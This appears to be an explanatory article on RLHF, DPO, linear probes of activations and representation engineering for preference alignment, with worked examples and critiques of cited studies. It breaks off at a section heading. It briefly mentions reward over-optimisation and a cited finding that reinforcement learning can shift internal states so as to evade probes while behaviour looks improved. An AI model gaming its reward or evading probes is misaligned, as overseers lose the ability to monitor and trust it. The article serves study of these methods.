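# Linear directions in model activations as targets for preference alignment, compared with RLHF

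## How RLHF works, and where a linear direction can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments about which responses are better. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. Training on large amounts of internet text makes the model good at continuing documents, which is not the same as answering a question well. In RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

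RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of a longer training sequence that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In his account, preference training deals mainly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Researchers have since tried to align models with human preferences by using linear directions in their activations. Activations, or hidden states, are long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Some properties of the text seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. If one direction separates the responses people prefer from those they reject, it might partly replace a reward model, or the training itself. A standard RLHF reward model already contains such a direction, which is one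 reason to explain how RLHF works before comparing the two approaches.

### From example responses to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, using a recipe that much subsequent work follows. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses with the ordinary next-token objective.

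Imitation is limited because good responses are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness can rarely be captured in one correct text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The second stage therefore collects preference pairs, each with one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the paper's running example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

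For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. The comparisons covered 33,000 training prompts. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on others. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 percent. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, about 73 percent.

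To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and dividing through gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected),

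where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 means 0.73 and a lead of 3 means 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand: they shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

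−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 for a gap of 1 in the wrong direction. The formula assumes that each response to a prompt has a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It models disagreement between annotators only as noise around that score.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

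In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the name in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. It receives a prompt x and writes a response y, and the reward model scores the result. As Lambert explains, the usual setup treats the whole response as one action with one reward, which makes it much simpler than the long chains of moves in a game. Training then maximises, on average over prompts and sampled responses,

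r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. The term with β in front is the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the bracket is log 10, about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the response's reward.

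The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. It was trained on responses much like the SFT model's and may be inaccurate on very different text, so without the penalty the policy could earn high scores without getting any better (over-optimisation). According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

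Sampling a token is a discrete step, so one cannot simply differentiate the reward through it. The classic solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in small, bounded steps. The policy writes a batch of responses. For every token in them, PPO estimates an advantage A, which says how much better things turned out than expected, and it takes the expectation from another network, the value model. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. If ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was written, PPO maximises

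min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the incentive to raise it further vanishes once the probability passes 0.12; if negative, the incentive to lower it vanishes below 0.08. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model. A long run of small clipped steps could still end up far away, hence the need for both.

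Classic PPO uses four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Labelers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. These gains reflect both SFT and reinforcement learning, but labelers also preferred the final models to models trained with SFT alone.

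### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a reinforcement learning loop. It begins with a known mathematical fact: for any reward function r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the form

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to one. This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, and Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that alignment in general can be seen as Bayesian inference. The formula is hard to use directly because computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible response.

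Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry looks only at the gap between their scores, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over the preference pairs:

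L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ),

with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Say that β = 0.1, that training has raised the log probability of y_c by 2 and lowered that of y_r by 3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the model's implied probability that people prefer y_c is 0.62. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest weight in the update. When the researchers left that weighting out, the model could degenerate.

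DPO removes the separate reward model, the value model and the sampling of new responses during training. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference model, which imposes the KL constraint implicitly, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those experiments did not settle how DPO compares with reinforcement learning on large models. Lambert, who trained some of the models that made DPO popular, writes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out despite its cost, though he admits its advantage is hard to quantify.

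The DPO loss is calculated only from probabilities of text. Changing those probabilities also changes the model's internal computation, but the loss doesn't specify how. Direction-based methods work directly on that computation.

### Activations and linear directions

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Liu and colleagues list lengths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to it. The running vector for a token is called the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine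 the probabilities of the next token.

Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. A layer processing the tenth token can use the first nine but not the eleventh, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the complete response.

A linear direction is a fixed vector v in the space of activations. The projection of an activation h onto v is v·h / |v|, the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the length of v. It measures how far h extends along v. If v tracks politeness, polite text should produce large projections and rude text small ones. A preference direction is a linear direction meant to separate responses people prefer from those they reject in the same way.

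One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label. A linear probe computes sigmoid(w·h + b) and adjusts the vector w and the number b until its predictions fit the labelled examples. The direction is w. A good fit on the training examples shows very little, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe has to be tested on examples that were not used to train it. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

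The difference-of-means method requires no fitting. It takes the average activations of the chosen responses and subtracts the average activations of the rejected ones. For example, if each activation has two numbers, two chosen responses might give (2, 0) and (3, 1), and two rejected responses (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5). The averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the direction is (2, −0.5). Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same answer. A difference vector is the result for a single pair, or for a single token under two conditions, of subtracting the activations under the dispreferred condition from those under the preferred one. Difference vectors may vary between examples, and averaging keeps only what they have in common.

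The two methods can give different directions from the same data. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the groups, so if chosen responses tend to be longer, it will include length. A probe accounts for how the entries of h vary together and can put most of its weight on a small but consistent difference. It may also pick up length if length helps it predict.

### The direction at the end of a reward model

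To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the unembedding, and trained the network to output a single number. In the standard implementation, which Lambert gives in code, the model reads the prompt and the response, takes the final-layer hidden state h at the last token, and passes it through one linear layer with a single output:

r = w·h,

apart from a constant, which cancels in every comparison. The vector w has the same length as h. It is a linear direction, and the reward is the projection of the activation onto it, multiplied by the length of w.

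As an example with two-number activations, let w = (0.5, −1), and suppose the chosen response gives h = (2, 0) and the rejected one gives h = (1, 0.5). The chosen response scores 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 1, and the rejected one scores 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a probability of sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73 that people prefer the chosen response. The ranking depends only on the direction of w, so doubling w would not change it, but the added length would double the gap and raise the probability to 0.88.

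Subtracting the feature vectors first gives the difference vector (1, −0.5), and w·(1, −0.5) is again 1. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that, with a linear score on given features, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model is logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. If the features stay fixed, this amounts to training a linear probe on difference vectors.

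Some reward models compute the score with a small network instead of a single linear step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the typical reward model as a shallow multilayer network on top of the last layer of a pretrained model. The score is then not linear in h, although the network's own last step is usually linear.

RLHF therefore already uses a linear direction, w, and differs from the newer methods mainly in what it trains. The gradient of the reward model's loss usually flows through w into all the layers below, so training changes the activations as well as w. In a model with 7 billion parameters and activations of length 4,096, w accounts for less than one parameter in a million. The newer methods mostly read features that the model already has, though some first fine-tune it on preference pairs to make the difference in its activations clearer.

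Suppose that for another prompt the chosen response gives (1, 0.5) and the rejected one gives (2, 0). The difference vector is (−1, 0.5), the opposite of the earlier one. If the activations stay fixed, no choice of w can rank both pairs correctly, because the score gap for one pair is always the negative of the gap for the other. Training an ordinary reward model can change its lower layers so that the two pairs no longer conflict. A method with fixed features has to use activations from another layer or token, or accept the error. However, it estimates only a few thousand numbers, so it can work with less data if the model already represents what people care about in a form that a direction can capture.

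Several of these methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a middle option between freezing a model and retraining all of it. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A share an inner dimension of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. The added matrices change the activations, and removing them restores the original model.

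Methods use preference directions in three ways. The first is as a training target. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains LoRA matrices to shift a model's activations along difference vectors. The second is as a source of reward, where a response's score depends on the position of its activations along the direction, and an ordinary training algorithm trains the model on that score. The third is steering, which adds the direction to a model's activations as it generates text and changes its behaviour without changing its weights.

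## What it means to say that hidden states contain preferences

Methods that align a language model through its activations start from the claim that hidden states carry information about human preferences that the model's outputs do not show. The claim combines four premises:

1. A linear probe on the activations predicts which of two responses people prefer, for pairs outside its training data.
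2. The probe does not owe its accuracy to surface cues such as length or formatting.
3. Moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The activations give more information about preferences than the model's output does, or than a reward model trained on outputs does.

Each premise needs its own test. A probe could rank every pair correctly using only word count, and a direction unrelated to word count could still have no effect on what the model writes. Prediction is the easiest premise to test, and most of the evidence concerns it.

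### Predicting preferences

Even held-out test data can overlap with the training data indirectly. One way to check is to randomly decide which response in each pair counts as chosen, then train and test the probe as before. With no real pattern to find, accuracy should fall to 50 percent. If it stays higher, information is leaking from the training set into the test set.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested prediction layer by layer. They started with three small open models already trained to follow instructions and used LoRA to make six versions of each, one per preference-training algorithm. The algorithms were PPO; GRPO; DPO; SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model; ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning; and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead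 of pairs. The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by an AI model, so a "preference" here is an AI rater's judgment.

For each version, the researchers took 10,000 pairs and recorded the residual stream at the last token of both the chosen and the rejected response. They subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's to get a difference vector Δ. Each pair entered the dataset twice, as +Δ with the label 1 and as −Δ with the label 0. They then fitted a logistic regression at every layer and kept the layer with the highest held-out accuracy. Apart from a constant term, this regression is a Bradley-Terry reward model with everything below the final weight vector frozen.

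The first number in each cell of the table is the probe's accuracy at the best layer, in percent. The second is the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades out of ten.

| Version | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 / 4.84 | 84.4 / 6.33 | 89.0 / 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 4.94 | 84.7 / 6.23 | 89.0 / 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6 / 4.59 | 84.6 / 6.62 | 89.1 / 7.33 |
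| GRPO | 81.8 / 4.69 | 94.6 / 6.36 | 94.8 / 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2 / 4.70 | 95.8 / 6.31 | 97.0 / 7.28 |
| DPO | 76.7 / 4.70 | 80.3 / 6.45 | 84.7 / 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9 / 4.70 | 78.6 / 2.12 | 85.4 / 5.41 |

On the starting models, the probe ranked 77 to 89 percent of pairs correctly. It did best at layer 11 in Llama, 19 in SmolLM3 and 24 in Qwen, all well before the last layer, from which a standard reward model computes its score. These results support the premise that a probe can predict preferences from hidden states, but there are reasons to think the accuracies are overestimates.

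The main problem is the mirrored copies. Any direction that classifies +Δ correctly also classifies −Δ correctly (again apart from the constant). If cross-validation puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe has in effect been trained on the test example. Sinha and colleagues describe no step that keeps the copies together. A probe with a few thousand weights can fit well over half of 10,000 random labels, so this leak could raise the reported accuracy considerably. Shuffling the labels would expose it, but they don't report doing so.

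The pairs also came from the version of UltraFeedback that each algorithm used for training, so pairs that were new to the probe may not have been new to the model. No other algorithm used KTO's version, so KTO's high accuracies could partly reflect different data. The comparison between GRPO and PPO is safer because those two shared a version. Of the two, only GRPO raised the probe's accuracy.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe could recover the original feedback from learned feedback patterns. They define such a pattern as a change in activations during preference training that improves the model's performance on the training objective. They used DPO to train four models, with between 70 million and 2 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless, and separately trained the same four to be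 toxic. They then took activations from the five layers whose weights had changed most and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The probe used the result to separate texts that the feedback would reward from texts that it would penalise. On test data it was right at least 99.8 percent of the time for every model and both tasks.

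### Ruling out surface cues

The InstructGPT labelers often disagreed with each other, so a probe that recovers feedback almost perfectly is probably solving an easier problem than predicting human preferences.

Marks and colleagues made their test texts by having another language model, LLaMA-3-8b, grade existing conversations for toxicity, danger and bias, and then generating positive, neutral and negative rewrites. The probe therefore had to distinguish harmful rewrites from harmless ones. The two groups differed mainly along a single axis, which accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the probe's inputs. A model with no preference training could probably separate these texts too, since harmful and harmless texts differ in vocabulary. The main results don't include a probe on the models before DPO, so the near-perfect accuracy can't be attributed to anything the models learned from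 feedback.

In another, harder test, the researchers trained three of the models with PPO to write positive film reviews. The reward added up individual words' sentiment scores from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 to +4. The probe then had to predict a score for each word. Its training labels took their sign from VADER and their size from the model's activations. For example, the further apart the activations for "great" and "okay" in the same sentence, the higher the label for "great".

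The probe's predictions barely matched the real scores. Marks and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.093 for the best model, so the probe put about 55 percent of word pairs in the right order. The values for the other two models, 0.042 and 0.023, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, when its true score was 2.7. The probe got the sign right for 76 to 92 percent of words, depending on the model and on whether the words were positive or negative, but its training labels already included the sign. Marks and colleagues suggest that word-level rewards may be too fine-grained for a linear model to recover from five layers. Whatever the reason, the experiment gives little support to the idea that activations record how strongly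 the feedback favoured something.

In ordinary preference pairs, the obvious surface cue is length. Suppose the longer response wins in 65 percent of pairs. A probe that mostly detects length might be right on 95 percent of those pairs and 24 percent of the rest, for a respectable overall accuracy of 70 percent. To rule this out, researchers can train a second classifier on length and formatting alone and see how much the activations add. They can also test the probe only on pairs where both responses are equally long, or where the shorter one won. Another control is to probe the same network with random weights. It still preserves a lot of information about its input, and anything the probe finds there did not come from training.

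Sinha and colleagues report none of these controls. Their 1,024-token limit may also have added a cue, because the probe reads the last token, and a response cut off at the limit ends mid-sentence.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, split preference into six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity, a surface cue, can therefore be measured separately from qualities such as correctness. Their benchmark, MRMBench, tests reward models instead of the models that write responses. They froze each reward model, took its final-layer activation at the end of a response, and trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses per dimension. They tested it on about 1,000 further responses. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per dimension, such as "harmful" and "harmless",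 and its hard version has three.

In the main results, average accuracy on the easy version ranged from 68.5 to 79.6 percent. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored highest. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, used as a baseline, scored 75.2 percent. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively in their representations, though none does best on every dimension.

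The main results do not include the accuracy a classifier would get by always giving the most common label, which is needed to judge these figures. Some of the scores look as if they came from classifiers that always gave the same answer. Five reward models of different sizes all score exactly 90.9 percent on complexity. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, scores 54.5 percent on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5 percent in the hard version. These add up to 100, as they would if the classifier always answered "harmful" with two labels and always "harmless" with three. On the easy version, UltraRM-13B has almost exactly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B in a different order, and the same average of 74.4 percent. If constant answers explain those scores, the best reward model in the table is only about five points more accurate on average than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

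Harmlessness is a clear exception. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9 percent on its easy version and 87.3 percent on its hard version, far above 54.5 and 45.5. MRMBench therefore supports the premise about prediction for harmlessness, and more weakly for the other dimensions. A separate verbosity label doesn't remove the influence of length from the other labels, since helpful responses may tend to be longer.

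### Decodable, used and believed

If a probe predicts preferences accurately and no surface cue explains its success, the preference is decodable, which means that someone outside the model can compute it from the activations. Whether the model uses the preference is a separate causal question. The residual stream carries a lot of information, and much of it may not affect how later layers produce a particular behaviour.

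Saying that a model believes one response is better than another is a stronger claim still. It implies that some internal state tracks quality across topics and wordings, and that the same state guides different kinds of behaviour, such as what the model writes, how it grades other texts, and how it answers when asked for its opinion. Even such a belief would not determine what the model tends to do. A model might accurately represent that people dislike rude answers and still write them, for example because the prompt asks it to play a rude character. The claim that DPO changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs only makes sense given these distinctions.

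To test whether a model uses a preference direction, researchers add the direction to the activations, or remove the activations' component along it, and see how the model's responses change. They should also try adding a random direction of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations can alter or damage the text. If the preference direction matters, subtracting it should make responses worse, as rated by a judge that wasn't used to find the direction.

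Sinha and colleagues did not intervene, and they describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. Their results do show that a probe can rank responses accurately even when the model's own answers are poor. KTO gave the most accurate probe for all three models, but their MT-Bench scores fell slightly. DPO made the probe less accurate for Llama and Qwen, and their MT-Bench scores rose slightly. Those score changes may be noise, since each score averages only 80 graded answers. The effect of ORPO on Llama is much too large to be noise. The model's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, yet the probe still ranked 78.6 percent of pairs correctly, a higher share than on the undamaged SmolLM3. The probe reads responses from a dataset, so it measures how the model represents text it receives rather than how well it writes.

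In their sentiment experiment, Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe features in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary and pick those related to the training task, then set the chosen features to zero. The average reward of the model's completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. This is weak evidence that the models use the preference information in their hidden states. The main results do not include the effect of removing an equal number of random features, and the researchers removed the features GPT-4 selected rather than the probe's own direction.

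Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, then used each in PPO to train the same language model. On every dimension of MRMBench, the accuracy with which a classifier decoded preferences from the reward model had a correlation above 0.8 with the trained language model's win rate. However, the reward models were trained on different amounts of data, and more data would improve both accuracy and win rate whether or not one caused the other. Intervening on the reward model's activations could test whether better decodability leads to better policies.

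### More information than the output

The premise that activations contain more than outputs is ambiguous, because "output" could mean the text of the response, the probabilities of its tokens, or the model's answer when asked to judge the response.

The claim that hidden states contain information about preferences that is missing from the output is partly false if taken literally. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the text and the model's weights could work out everything the activations contain about a response. The model's scores for all possible tokens, or logits, also far outnumber the entries in the last layer's activation, so one can generally recover that activation from them, except for its overall scale. Activations may still be more convenient to use, because a simple classifier with a limited number of labelled examples might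 extract a preference from them more easily than from a particular summary of the output. Evidence for the claim therefore depends on the baseline the activations are compared with.

The idea comes from earlier research on truthfulness. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets and marked each answer as right or wrong. They then compared linear probes with methods that use only outputs, such as measuring the model's confidence from the logits of the tokens in its answer or asking the model whether its answer is true.

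The probe worked best at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, it reached an AUC of 0.85 on trivia questions, against 0.75 for the best output-based method, and 0.92 against 0.71 on mathematics problems. The gap was widest, at 0.92 against 0.59, on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the probe's lead was smaller on trivia (0.83 against 0.79) and mathematics (0.95 against 0.89).

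This comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. A fairer baseline would train a classifier on the full logits or the text, using the same labels. The probe may also have learned to recognise questions the model tends to get wrong. When Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral-7b-instruct at the end of the question, before it had written anything, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.82 on the same three datasets.

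Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of question difficulty. The model generated 30 answers to each question, and the probe chose one. When the model showed no preference for the right answer, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Every candidate answered the same question, so the probe must have been using something about the answers. Preference pairs also compare answers to the same prompt, so this is the paper's most relevant result here.

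The extra information was mostly specific to one kind of task. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but most of that success disappeared once the researchers subtracted the best confidence measure's performance. The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate mechanisms for truthfulness. A preference probe that beats the model's outputs on UltraFeedback might likewise lose its advantage on other prompts.

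On the project's website, Orgad and colleagues write that the result "hints that the LLM knows the right answer". Their experiment shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can often pick out the right answer from the activations. The poor transfer between tasks counts against the stronger reading, since a general belief that an answer is true should look similar for film trivia and arithmetic. In 2025 Gekhman and colleagues followed up by formally defining this "hidden knowledge" and studying its extent. Such signals may also be fragile. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning can shift internal states in ways that weaken or evade probes, even when the model's behaviour appears to improve.

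A proper test of a preference probe would compare it with at least three baselines on the same pairs: the probabilities the model gives to the two responses, the model's choice when asked which is better, and a reward model fine-tuned from the same starting point. The fine-tuned reward model is the hardest to beat, and a probe on frozen activations would have to need fewer labels or generalise better to new prompts. Sinha and colleagues report none of these comparisons. The premise that hidden states contain preferences matters most to methods such as SWIFT and RLFR, which compute rewards from those states.

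Huo and colleagues tested whether a reward model's final activation can show when its score is unreliable. They used labelled responses to find typical activations for each label on each of the six dimensions. During PPO, they discarded any response whose activation was far from all of these, assuming that its reward was unreliable. The resulting model had a win rate of 62.5 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for ordinary PPO and 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number of responses at random. The activation seems to have contained useful information that was missing from the score. But these win rates come from a single training run, and the typical activations depended on labelled data that ordinary PPO did not have. The experiment also did not test whether the policy's own activations contain more information than a reward model does.

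### Is this more than an ordinary probe?

Representation engineering finds a direction for a high-level concept, such as honesty, and uses it both to detect the concept and to control the model. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a forum post, objects that the paper introducing the approach does not demonstrate much value beyond linear probes, a well-known technique. As far as the post's author could tell, an ordinary linear classifier detected concepts just as well in the paper's own comparison.

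Dan H. had answered a similar objection by noting that the direction can also edit the model. The post cites his answer and accepts that this is a real difference. A probe trained in the standard way probably works less well for editing, perhaps because later layers ignore the small differences it relies on. A difference of means can serve for both detection and editing. The post then argues that anyone who cares about control for its own sake should compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning or DPO, which the paper did not appear to do.

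Adding a direction to the activations may have an unexpected effect even if the direction detects a concept well. In the post's example, a lying direction might represent that the text already contains a lie. Adding it could make the model continue as though it were completing a dishonest document, rather than make it intend to lie. A preference direction could have the same problem. If it comes from finished responses, it may represent that a good answer has just ended, and the effect of adding it halfway through a sentence is not obvious.

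According to the post, representation engineering should need less data than fine-tuning or DPO to control a model, but it is unclear how much this matters. It could matter quite a lot for preference alignment, because human comparisons are expensive to collect. To show this advantage, researchers would have to train with the direction and with DPO on the same preference pairs, then repeat the comparison with fewer and fewer pairs.

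## Training hidden states towards preferred activations

Representation engineering can also change a model's weights. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach and describes a fine-tuning method called low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). LoRRA trains a model so that its activations shift without any intervention while it generates text. Representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), developed by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, keeps LoRRA's training loss but adds an earlier stage in which models learn what people prefer.

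### LoRRA

LoRRA needs no preference labels. It takes ordinary questions with answers and runs each question and its unchanged answer through a frozen model under three prompts: a neutral one, a positive one that asks for a quality such as honesty, and a negative one that asks for the opposite. At each chosen layer and token, it subtracts the activation under the negative prompt from the activation under the positive prompt to get a contrast vector. LoRRA then trains LoRA matrices on the model's attention weights, which control how a token draws on earlier tokens. The target for each activation under the neutral prompt is its original value plus α times the contrast vector.

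Zou and colleagues also tried a fixed direction, which they usually computed as the main axis of variation among many difference vectors. A fixed direction shifts activations the same way whatever the input, and they found contrast vectors considerably stronger for controlling a model. But using contrast vectors during generation requires running extra prompts for every input. LoRRA needs those extra prompts only during training, and the finished matrices merge into the weights.

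A prompt that asks for honesty helps only if the model already represents honesty. Liu and colleagues accept that chat models such as LLaMA-2-chat represent it, but they argue that a model with little or no alignment training must first learn what people prefer, or the two prompts will not produce a useful difference in its activations.

### The RAHF algorithm

RAHF has two versions, which differ in how they teach preferences. The version called SCIT, for contrastive instruction tuning of a single model, uses two written instructions. One describes a good, respectful and honest assistant and lists the virtues of its answers, while the other describes a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant with the corresponding vices. In each preference pair, the chosen response goes with the good instruction and the rejected response with the bad one. For a query q, a response r, its matching instruction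 p and the opposite instruction p*, the loss is

−log π(r | p, q) − log sigmoid( log π(r | p, q) − log π(r | p*, q) ).

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second makes a response more probable under its own instruction than under the other. If the two log probabilities are −40 and −42, the gap is 2 and the second term is 0.13. DPO has a similar loss but compares two responses to one prompt, whereas SCIT compares one response under two prompts. Liu and colleagues omitted the supervised loss in their experiments, which appears to leave only the second term.

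The other version, RAHF-Dual, uses SFT to train one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.

To get the difference vectors, Liu and colleagues ran the same query and response through these teachers under both conditions. With SCIT, one model processes the text under each instruction. With Dual, the preferred model processes it with the good instruction and the dispreferred model with the bad one. Padding keeps each response token at the same position in both runs. The researchers recorded the activations A+ and A− at every token in several middle layers and computed v = A+ − A−.

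Unlike the last-token differences of Sinha and colleagues, v does not compare a long response with a short one, because both runs contain the same text. Length can still affect v indirectly, because a teacher that has learned from longer responses may also represent a tendency to write more.

Finally, the researchers attached LoRA matrices to the base model and trained them with the loss

‖ A_LoRA − (A_base + α·v) ‖²,

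where A_base is the activation without the LoRA matrices and A_LoRA is the activation with them.

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. At one token, the preferred condition gives A+ = (1.4, 0.9) and the dispreferred condition gives A− = (0.8, 1.1), so their difference is v = (0.6, −0.2). If the base activation is (1.0, 0.5) and α = 2, the target is (1.0 + 1.2, 0.5 − 0.4) = (2.2, 0.1). LoRA matrices normally add nothing at first, so the loss starts at 1.2² + 0.4² = 1.6. If training moves the activation to (1.9, 0.2), the loss falls to 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1. This loss does not use the model's output probabilities.

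In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues set α to 5 and targeted every second layer between layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model. For Dual, they used only the first 64 tokens of each response, because the instruction's influence fades later in the text. After training, the model no longer needs the teachers or the instructions.

### Many directions, learned from text

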